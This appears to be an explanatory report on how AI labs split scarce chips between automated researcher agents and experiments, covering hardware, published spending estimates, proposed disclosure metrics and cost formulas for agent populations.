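# Dividing compute between automated AI researchers and their experiments

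## Why automated researchers and experiments draw on the same chips

AI companies have begun to use their own language models as researchers. The model runs inside a program that lets it read files, write and execute code, and start jobs on a computing cluster. Such a system is usually called an agent. Agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments they plan, and a company has a limited number of those chips at any one time, so it has to decide how many should run agents and how many should run experiments.

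An agent might investigate whether a new mixture of training data makes a language model better at mathematics. It reads the logs and score tables of earlier runs, plans a comparison between two small models that are identical except for their data, and writes the code. The job waits in a queue until 64 chips are free. The two models then train on those chips for ten hours, while the agent occasionally checks for problems. When training ends, a test program gives both models several thousand mathematics problems, and the agent studies the scores and decides what to try next.

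The agent's reading, planning, coding, checking and analysing count as researcher inference, the compute a lab uses to run models that do its research. The 640 chip-hours of training and the mathematics test count as experiment compute. While the job is queued, the agent generates nothing and uses almost no compute.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who imagined having 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They thought the copies would speed up the design, coding and analysis of experiments. Small experiments had the most to gain, because they tend to take more coding time than computing time. Most of the researchers thought the main remaining limit would be the time experiments take to run, and one described a backlog of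 jobs already waiting for compute. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own networks. The scenario also gave the company enough extra compute to run all the copies, so it assumed that researchers and experiments would not compete for chips.

### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, one token at a time.

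Experiments are small training runs, ablations (runs that leave out one ingredient to see what it contributed) and evaluations. The final training run comes after the experiments and produces the weights of the model the lab releases. Product serving is inference for customers and other outside users. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, including experiments, training data generation, researcher inference and training runs, but not product serving.

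These categories depend on the purpose of the work. The mathematics test above counts as part of the experiment even though it consists of inference. So do trials of reinforcement learning, in which a model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Someone who saw only that a chip was generating tokens could not tell whether it was running a researcher, an experiment or a customer's request.

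Labs own chips of several generations and makers, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia processor sold widely in 2023 and 2024. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts by processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed. One H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The unit suits training better than inference, and Dean switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates how many research agents a lab could run. The inference chip he imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s by processing performance and 200 by memory bandwidth.

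### How far the chips are interchangeable

Two measures are needed because the two phases of inference use a chip differently. Ma and Patterson (2026) describe these phases in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, much as training does. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. An agent's work involves both phases, since reading old logs is mostly prefill, while long reasoning and writing code are decode.

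The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases, makes the difference exact. The speed a chip can reach is the smaller of two numbers:

speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), and I is the number of operations performed on each byte. With Dean's round figures for the H100, P is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and B is 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so the arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet at about 280 operations per byte. Decoding for a single user performs only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. It therefore uses less than half a percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

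Serving many requests together reduces the memory traffic per request, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each request has its own key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip must read separately. Bandwidth limits this part of the work however many requests share the chip, and the caches also fill up the memory. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), an analytical model of a small language model serving one request, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic speed did not reduce it. In *FengHuang* (2025), the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

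Training uses arithmetic heavily, and a run spread across many chips needs high-bandwidth links because the chips repeatedly exchange large amounts of data. Ma and Patterson explain that decode on several chips instead sends small, frequent messages, so low latency matters more than bandwidth.

General-purpose GPUs, the graphics-derived processors that Nvidia and others sell, do both jobs, and so do most of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). These chips are inefficient at decode, however. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that a large model needs several GPUs just to hold it in memory, so whoever runs it has to buy a lot of arithmetic capacity along with the memory. While a GPU writes out an agent's reasoning, the arithmetic units that a training experiment would use are mostly idle.

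Chips can be switched from large training runs to inference more easily than the reverse. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run many copies of it. Inference can also be spread over many sites, whereas a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place. GPUs scattered across several data centres could serve agents, and probably small trials like the one above, but would be of little use for a final training run.

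Chips designed for one job reduce this freedom to varying degrees. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. In April, Google announced the TPU 8t for training, which has more arithmetic capacity and faster links, and the TPU 8i for inference, which has more memory bandwidth. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", so a lab could still run experiments on an 8i, though less efficiently.

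Other designs are more specialised for inference. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes the LPX architecture of the chip company Groq, which keeps the working data in small, very fast memory on the chip and passes a model through many chips in sequence. This design has no room for the gradients and optimiser records that training must store, which are several times the size of the weights, so a lab cannot switch the hardware to training when its priorities change. In June, OpenAI (2026) presented its own chip, Jalapeño, as a fresh design for language-model inference and "not a general-purpose accelerator". The company plans the first deployment by the end of 2026 and does not claim that the chip can train models.

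Inference-only chips, which can run agents but not experiments, mostly move the competition to an earlier date, when the lab decides how much of each kind of chip to order. Both kinds draw on the same electricity and, in many designs, on the same high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* describes as in short supply. Once the chips are installed, a wrong guess about the split is harder to correct, though a lab can still gain some flexibility by moving customers onto inference chips and giving the freed GPUs to experiments.

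### What a chip-hour costs the lab

Automated researchers run on chips that a lab could otherwise use for experiments. Adding a hundred agents therefore leaves fewer chips for experiments, whereas hiring a hundred people only divides the same number of chips among more researchers. The opportunity cost of running the agents is the best other use of their chips, which might be an experiment, a customer's request or further work on the next model.

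If a lab could rent any number of chips at short notice, that cost would equal the rent. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) gives a market rate of $6.53 an hour for an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, in late November 2026. A chip running all year at that rate costs about $57,000, and a manager could decide whether to use an agent by comparing its bill with a salary. In a shortage, this comparison fails because the lab cannot replace the chip-hour at the listed price. The hour is then worth whatever the lab would have learned from the displaced experiment, which may be worth much more than $6.53.

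Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company had plenty of cash, $131 billion by Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but chips take time to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A rich buyer can get capacity sooner when another company has chips to spare. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic signed agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026 and expected the full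 capacity in December. Even that wait, though short for the industry, is far too long for an agent with an experiment in the queue.

Electricity sets a second limit, because buying more chips adds no usable compute if a lab cannot power them. Vahdat names both power and chip supply as constraints on today's data centres. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Amazon was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia systems while some of its data centres lacked the power to run them, and that it kept part of the equipment in warehouses.

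The shortage may not last, and some evidence from late 2026 suggests it is easing. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of start-ups in the same position. But the H200 is now an old chip, so giving up the lease doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has spare compute, and Parekh also reports that rents for one Blackwell model have risen 48% since late August. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November that chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers, though supply still lagged behind demand in the short term. In a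 real glut, inference for automated researchers would compete with experiments only for money, as human researchers' wages do now. At the end of 2026 the market had loosened somewhat, but a glut still looked some way off.

### Two expectations

How much all this matters depends on how much inference the researchers need, and here informed people expect opposite things.

Dean expects automated researchers to need little compute. He projects that a leading lab will raise the share of its compute that runs AI researchers from 1% in 2024 to 6% in 2027, and the share for experiments from 4% to 35%. On his assumptions about models and chips, 6% would be enough to run hundreds of thousands of fast copies. A larger share would leave less compute for experiments, which would be scarcer than research labour. Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess, but his reasoning is consistent with what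 Forethought's interviewees said about waiting for experiments to run.

The opposite expectation is based on models that get better results by thinking longer. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. He adds that the first systems to match human workers might for a time cost more than those workers. Ord is writing about AI models in general use, but the same arithmetic applies to a lab's automated researchers. If Dean's agents needed ten times as much inference as he assumes, running the same number of them would take 60% of the lab's compute. With 35% going to experiments, 5% would be left for training, customers and everything else.

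No lab would accept that division. It would run fewer agents or let them think less, and its loss would depend on how much the extra thinking improved the research. Dean and Ord disagree less than the figures suggest, because each allows for the other's mechanism. Dean expects the best models to shrink to a fifth of their size during 2027, which reduces the compute needed per token, and Ord accepts that the gains from longer thinking often level off. They differ on whether the amount of thinking that is useful for good research will grow faster than the compute per token falls.

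## Counting where a lab's compute goes now

Dean starts from an estimate that AI researchers used 1% of a leading lab's compute in 2024. Checking it would require a full account of how the lab used its chips that year. Companies keep such accounts for planning but publish little of them, so outsiders have pieced together partial accounts from press reports, share prospectuses and the logs of open projects.

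### Drawing up the account

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests sorting a lab's compute into seven uses: pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text; mid-training on smaller, selected data; post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant; evaluation; experimentation; internal inference, such as coding and research agents; and external deployment. These uses overlap, because an experiment often consists of a small pre-training run followed by an evaluation, so the lab again has to classify work by its purpose.

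Suppose an agent testing a new data mixture asks another model to write 50,000 practice problems for the trial. The tokens the agent uses to plan and to write its request are researcher inference. The compute that generates the problems, which are synthetic data, belongs to the experiment. If the lab later generates far more of them for a model it plans to release, that compute belongs to training. Training also includes the attempts a model writes during its reinforcement learning, known as rollouts, and the tokens of any second model that grades them. The compute for an evaluation belongs in the same category as whatever it evaluates. But an agent that checks another agent's code for mistakes is doing a researcher's job, so its tokens are researcher inference.

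Some compute is hard to classify. A lab's engineers may use the same coding agent to repair the billing page, which is internal inference but not research. A large run can use as much compute as a final training run, but it doesn't count as one if the lab never releases the model. Chips also sit idle between jobs, and it makes sense to count that time toward the project that reserved them, since nobody else could use them.

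### Dollars, chip-hours or operations

Researchers usually measure training in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications) a job performs. Finance departments count dollars, and whoever runs the cluster counts chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into another with a formula:

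cost = FLOP / (P × u × 3600) × price per chip-hour

P is again the chip's peak number of operations per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the job achieves. Everything before the price is the number of chip-hours. A run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100s at 25% utilisation takes about 22 million chip-hours, which cost $44 million at $2 an hour.

Two jobs that cost the same can therefore perform very different amounts of arithmetic. Denain and Wu expect experiments to have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, whereas engineers tune final runs to keep the hardware busy. If a lab uses 10% of its chip-hours for final runs at 30% utilisation and 90% for experiments at 15%, final runs account for 10% of the bill but 18% of the operations.

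The gap is wider for automated researchers because their decoding uses little of a chip's arithmetic speed. If agents took 10% of a lab's chip-hours at 3% utilisation, and everything else ran at 30%, the agents would account for only about 1% of the operations. The 3% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, Denain and Wu give utilisation ranges of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training.

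Counting in FLOP would thus make researcher inference look almost negligible in a lab where it occupied a tenth of the chips. Chip-hours are better for judging whether agents crowd out experiments, because an experiment needs a whole chip and can't use one that an agent occupies, however little arithmetic the agent does on it. Dollars are a reasonable substitute if the lab pays similar prices for all its chips.

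### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. OpenAI rented practically all its chips that year, so its cloud bill covers nearly everything it used. The estimate draws on documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, so only part of the research bill was counted in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which implies a research bill of $2 billion. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute, compared with roughly $2 billion for inference.

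Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of each model's final run for releases between spring 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. For GPT-4o and the others, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. The total for all the released models was about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of spending on R&D compute.

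Most of that total depends on a single model, whose cluster Epoch AI sized partly from satellite images. But the conclusion would hold even if all three GPT-4.5 ranges were at their upper ends, because the run would then have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute. A three-year amortisation schedule would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 8%. The underlying documents are weaker evidence because their figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections. Epoch AI finds them plausible because OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion that year and still made a large loss, which fits a compute bill of about $6 billion.

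The other $4.5 billion is a remainder, and Epoch AI did not observe how OpenAI used it. It includes trial runs, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and any coding-agent inference that OpenAI booked as research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole remainder as experiment compute. That is probably about right for 2024, when coding agents were still weak. For 2026, the same subtraction would combine the compute used to run automated researchers with the compute used for their experiments.

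### Two Chinese companies and two open projects

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They set the release window one quarter later than the spending period, because a company pays to develop a model some months before releasing it. To account for uncertainty, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any undisclosed training sizes.

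| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the research behind those models remains in the R&D total. Z.ai's figure for the final runs' share is probably too high. The company disclosed what it paid outside providers for compute but not the cost of its own research servers, so its true R&D total is larger.

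Denain and Wu had reason to expect final training runs to take a larger share of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI, because developers behind the frontier can skip many experiments by copying what already works from publications or the leading models' output. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open. Final runs still took a minority of R&D compute at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others.

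Direct records exist for some smaller projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs provided by the French laboratory Kyutai for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. The logs cover 3,534 training runs over nine months. Kyutai ran all of them on identical machines, so the researchers could add up GPU-hours without converting anything. Architecture design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and training the final models less than 4%. Another 11% went to ablations and safety analyses, much of it to support the published paper.

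The Moshi logs also show that inference can be part of an experiment. Kyutai regularly paused training to test the models on data they had not learned from. These tests used 10% of the compute, equivalent to running one GPU for more than 35 years, and about a quarter of the larger evaluations went to producing samples for people to judge. Dividing the compute into "training" and "inference" would separate these tests from the experiments they belonged to.

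The final run's share of compute can vary widely even within one project. It made up about 15% of the compute used to develop Helium, Moshi's fairly conventional text model, but about 2.5% for the main speech model, a new kind of system. OpenAI's share, a tenth, lies between them, which is plausible for a company that was both refining a familiar design and developing its first reasoning models.

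The Allen Institute for AI is similarly open about its OLMo models. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that it has published development costs by model size and by training stage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account of OLMo 3 by Morrison, Smith and Strubell, and describe its proportions as similar to OpenAI's.

Kyutai's logs are better evidence than Epoch AI's estimate by subtraction because they record what each run was for. But they cover only training runs, so they would not include the compute used by a coding assistant that helped write the experiments.

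### How much compute the labs have now

OpenAI's 2024 budget is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
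| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest, because the company has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the added power by the power each type of chip draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

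Anthropic's figure is less certain. It starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year and that its Google and Amazon chips were cheaper. If cheaper chips are the reason, Anthropic would look smaller relative to OpenAI when compute is measured in dollars than when it is measured in chip-hours.

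Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and it isn't obvious whether that compute should count towards the developer's total. Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, so Epoch AI includes it. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent capacity at Microsoft, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including or excluding this compute can change a company's total by 10% to 25%. The choice matters for research because the developer may not be able to switch those chips to experiments.

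OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of the reported figures. R&D's share fell from almost three-quarters in 2024, but R&D spending rose by about 60%, to about $8 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. At Anthropic, research and training took the majority of compute spending in 2025.

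### The missing entry for researcher inference

These accounts separate R&D from serving, and some also separate final runs from other R&D, but they don't show how much of that other R&D compute goes to automated researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues collected the available evidence on what labs spend on staff, experiments and researcher inference. They found estimates of varying quality for staff and experiments, but their table lists "No data available" for inference as a share of R&D spending.

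The nearest thing they found was a remark in OpenAI's July launch announcement for GPT-5.6 that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. OpenAI gave no starting point, but because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% at the beginning of the year. This is consistent with Dean's figure for 2024 but does little to confirm it. By July the share could have been 5%, up from 0.05%, or 20%, up from 0.2%. At 5% the agents would use little of the research compute, while at 20% they would already be taking a lot of it from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that the share was still low compared with staff and experiments.

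If half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 went to R&D, each percentage point of its R&D compute amounted to nearly 9,000 H100-equivalents.

The missing share also limits what economists can say about AI speeding up its own development. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, research effort grows with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. One of their two methods puts that growth at

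γ × S<sub>K</sub>

S<sub>K</sub> is researcher inference as a share of all R&D spending, including salaries. γ measures how far a more capable model can substitute for more copies, and rough estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. By one calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or training compute if a one-point increase raised research effort by more than 15%. With those values of γ, S<sub>K</sub> would have to be at least half to meet that threshold.

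Their other method starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with the company's models. It gives 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an upper limit. The first method would give the same 9% only if the inference share were between 30% and 60%, far higher than they believe it is. So either the survey greatly overstates the gain or the first method misses much of what the models contribute. A published figure for the inference share would help settle which.

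More detailed figures on agent use have since appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds very fast growth in the same kind of spending. Both use the prices that outside customers pay, which include a profit margin. Converting these figures into a share of compute would also require the average use across all researchers, the cost of producing the tokens and the size of OpenAI's research cluster.

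### A metric that would supply it

Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their inference spending by field and over time. Chan and colleagues had already detailed a similar request in March 2026, as one of 14 proposed measures of how far AI has automated AI research. Under their metric on the distribution of compute usage, a company would report how many operations it devotes to each of the seven uses listed earlier. A rise in internal inference's share of the total, not just its amount, would suggest growing automation, especially if internal inference grew faster than inference for customers.

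Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of measuring how a company divides its compute as "moderate to high". Frontier companies almost certainly track their compute closely already, to control costs and to reserve hardware months ahead for pre-training. Sorting the work into categories is harder, and companies would have to build new tools to do it. Chan and colleagues suggest one program that labels each job as it enters the cluster and another that labels the logs of internal agents and chats. The second could distinguish an agent planning an experiment from one fixing the billing page.

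If a lab found a way to run its agents with half the compute, their share of compute would fall without any drop in automation. Companies might also define the categories differently, so a trend within one company would be more reliable than a comparison between two. Measuring compute in FLOP would also understate the agents' use of the chips, for the reason given above, a problem Chan and colleagues do not discuss. Reporting chip-hours for each category would largely correct this.

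Companies may not agree to publish this data. Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from it how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only totals for the industry. Such totals could show whether researcher inference was growing, but outsiders would still have to estimate how any one lab divides its compute.

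They also propose a less sensitive measure, the share of all R&D spending that goes to compute, which companies could calculate from their existing accounts. This share would rise just as much if a lab kept its staff and bought more experiments as it would if the lab replaced staff with agents.

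## Working out what a population of automated researchers costs

A lab that won't publish researcher inference as a share of its compute may still disclose how many agents it runs or how much they spend. Outsiders can build an estimate from such figures. In chip-hours per day, a population of agents uses

A × H × T × c × (1 + m) / q

A is the number of agents, H the hours each one runs per day, T the tokens an agent processes per hour, and c the chip-hours per token. The overhead terms are m, the compute for monitoring the agents as a fraction of what the agents use, and q, the fraction of the time that the chips set aside for agents are busy.

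### Tokens per agent-hour

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, generated roughly 70 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. An agent that generated tokens at that speed a quarter of the time, and spent the rest waiting for experiments, would produce 63,000 tokens an hour for about 95 cents. Fifty such agents running day and night would cost about $414,000 a year, roughly what a lab might pay one researcher.

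That sum covers only what the agents write. Before each action, the model also has to read the conversation so far, including any code and logs the agent has opened. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. An agent acting that often with a history of 100,000 tokens would read 4.5 million tokens an hour, about 70 times as many as it wrote.

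The key-value cache saves most of the work of processing that text, so the chip doesn't have to repeat it, and model providers charge less for cached text. Even so, reading can make up most of the bill. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the research firm's own agent use costs about $5 per million tokens on average. At that rate, the agent in the example would cost $23 an hour instead of 95 cents, though heavy caching would lower this.

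One of Anthropic's own projects cost a similar amount. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for more than 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. That figure may include the agents' experiments, in which case inference alone cost less.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

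When more agents share a chip, each token takes less chip time, but each agent runs more slowly. Dean gives the example of a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 of the inference chips he imagines for 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second.

To run as many copies as possible (a copy is one agent's separate stream of text), Dean puts the whole model on every chip. The weights occupy 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes and fills the remaining 11 with the key-value caches of 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes each. At each step, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, and produces one token for every copy. It can do this 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

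To make the copies fast, Dean spreads the model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. The ten chips together can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step reads 5.3 terabytes, almost all of it weights. Each copy then produces about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies.

Both results come from the same formula:

tokens per second per copy = k × B / (W + b × C)

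Here k is the number of chips the model is spread over, B the memory bandwidth of one chip, W the size of the weights, b the number of copies sharing them (the batch size), and C the size of one copy's cache. Dean expects a leading lab to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 of these chips in early 2027. The formula also reproduces this intermediate case if the model is spread over four chips and each group of four serves 300 copies. The table scales the case down to 1,000 chips.

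| Chips per model | Copies sharing it | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Chips running the fastest copies produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens as the same chips running the slow copies, because they read 5 terabytes of weights for every ten tokens instead of every 440. Each of Dean's chips has the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s, so the slow arrangement yields about 100 tokens a second per H100 and the fastest about seven. An agent that writes 63,000 tokens an hour would need a sixth of an H100 at the slow speed and 2.6 H100s at the fastest, not counting the compute for what it reads.

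The intermediate arrangement looks much better because its copies run five times as fast as the slow ones, while total output is only 13% lower. On these numbers, a lab would have little reason to run its agents at 45 tokens a second unless it needed an enormous number of them.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the cache. Dean assumes that each copy keeps a history of 20,000 tokens in a model with 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. A full record of that history would need about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per number, so his 25 gigabytes imply about tenfold compression. Without compression, only 44 copies would fit on a chip. The history is also short for an agent that has spent hours reading code and logs. With the 100,000 tokens assumed earlier, the number of slow copies on 1,000 chips would fall from 440,000 to 88,000, even with compression.

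The fastest copies hardly depend on the cache, but they need extremely fast links between chips. At 1,350 tokens a second, each of the model's 250 layers must finish in about three microseconds, including any exchange of data among the ten chips. Dean assumes these exchanges cause no delay. If they doubled the time per layer, the copies would run at half the speed and each token would take twice as much chip time.

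How much a lab gains from faster agents depends on how long its experiments take. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens between one experiment and the next. That takes 37 minutes at 45 tokens a second and just over a minute at 1,350. If each experiment runs for ten hours, the faster agent shortens the whole cycle by only 6%. If each experiment takes ten minutes, the cycle becomes four times as fast. Fast copies suit quick tests and debugging, while many slower copies suit long experiments that can run side by side, provided the lab has enough chips to run them all.

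Dean guesses that labs will value copies and speed about equally in 2027. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, as additional copies add less and less to the research.

### The number of agents and their hours

Anthropic's 30,000 agents amount to 720,000 agent-hours a day. The agent count covers one internal platform, so the company may have had more running elsewhere. It doesn't show which models the agents used, how much text they processed, or how many were waiting for a job to finish. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes their work as research and engineering, so some of it may not be research.

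Anthropic disclosed that safety received about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. It must have had a total for AI-driven research to calculate the second percentage, so it apparently measures this compute, but it published only the percentage.

OpenAI measures its agents by running time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the time of subagents, which other agents launch to handle part of a task. That is about one agent running day and night for every person in the organisation. Before June, the agents' combined running time was less than the humans' working time.

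An agent's running time doesn't measure how much compute it uses or how much research it produces. An agent waiting for a test may add an hour to the total while using hardly any compute, and another may spend the hour pursuing a mistake. Mink makes the same point about output in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Agents also take up human time. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

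In public figures, AI progress has sped up much less than agent use has grown, though the figures come from different companies. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median output-token use among active users in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed AI was responsible for much of the acceleration, but a lab that runs ten times as many agents should not expect ten times as much research.

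The overheads raise the cost further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Dean's assumptions imply only 5%.

Idle capacity is harder to estimate from outside the lab. If a lab reserves enough chips for its busiest hour and uses 70% of them on average, its agents effectively cost 43% more than they would at full use. Waiting agents complicate the estimate because their caches can occupy memory while they generate nothing. The lab can move those caches to cheaper storage, or delete them and reprocess the text later, which saves memory but adds work when the agent resumes.

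With Dean's slow copies, the 50 agents from the earlier example would write 75.6 million tokens a day, using 212 H100-hours. Monitoring would add 20%, bringing the total to 255. If the chips are busy 70% of the time, the total rises to 364, the equivalent of 15 H100s running continuously. Reading long histories would add to that.

### From API prices to chips

OpenAI also reports the dollar value of the inference its researchers' agents use, based on the API prices that outside customers pay. Its chart shows that the median researcher's daily use was near zero in February 2026 and about $150 in June. In mid-August, the median was more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400.

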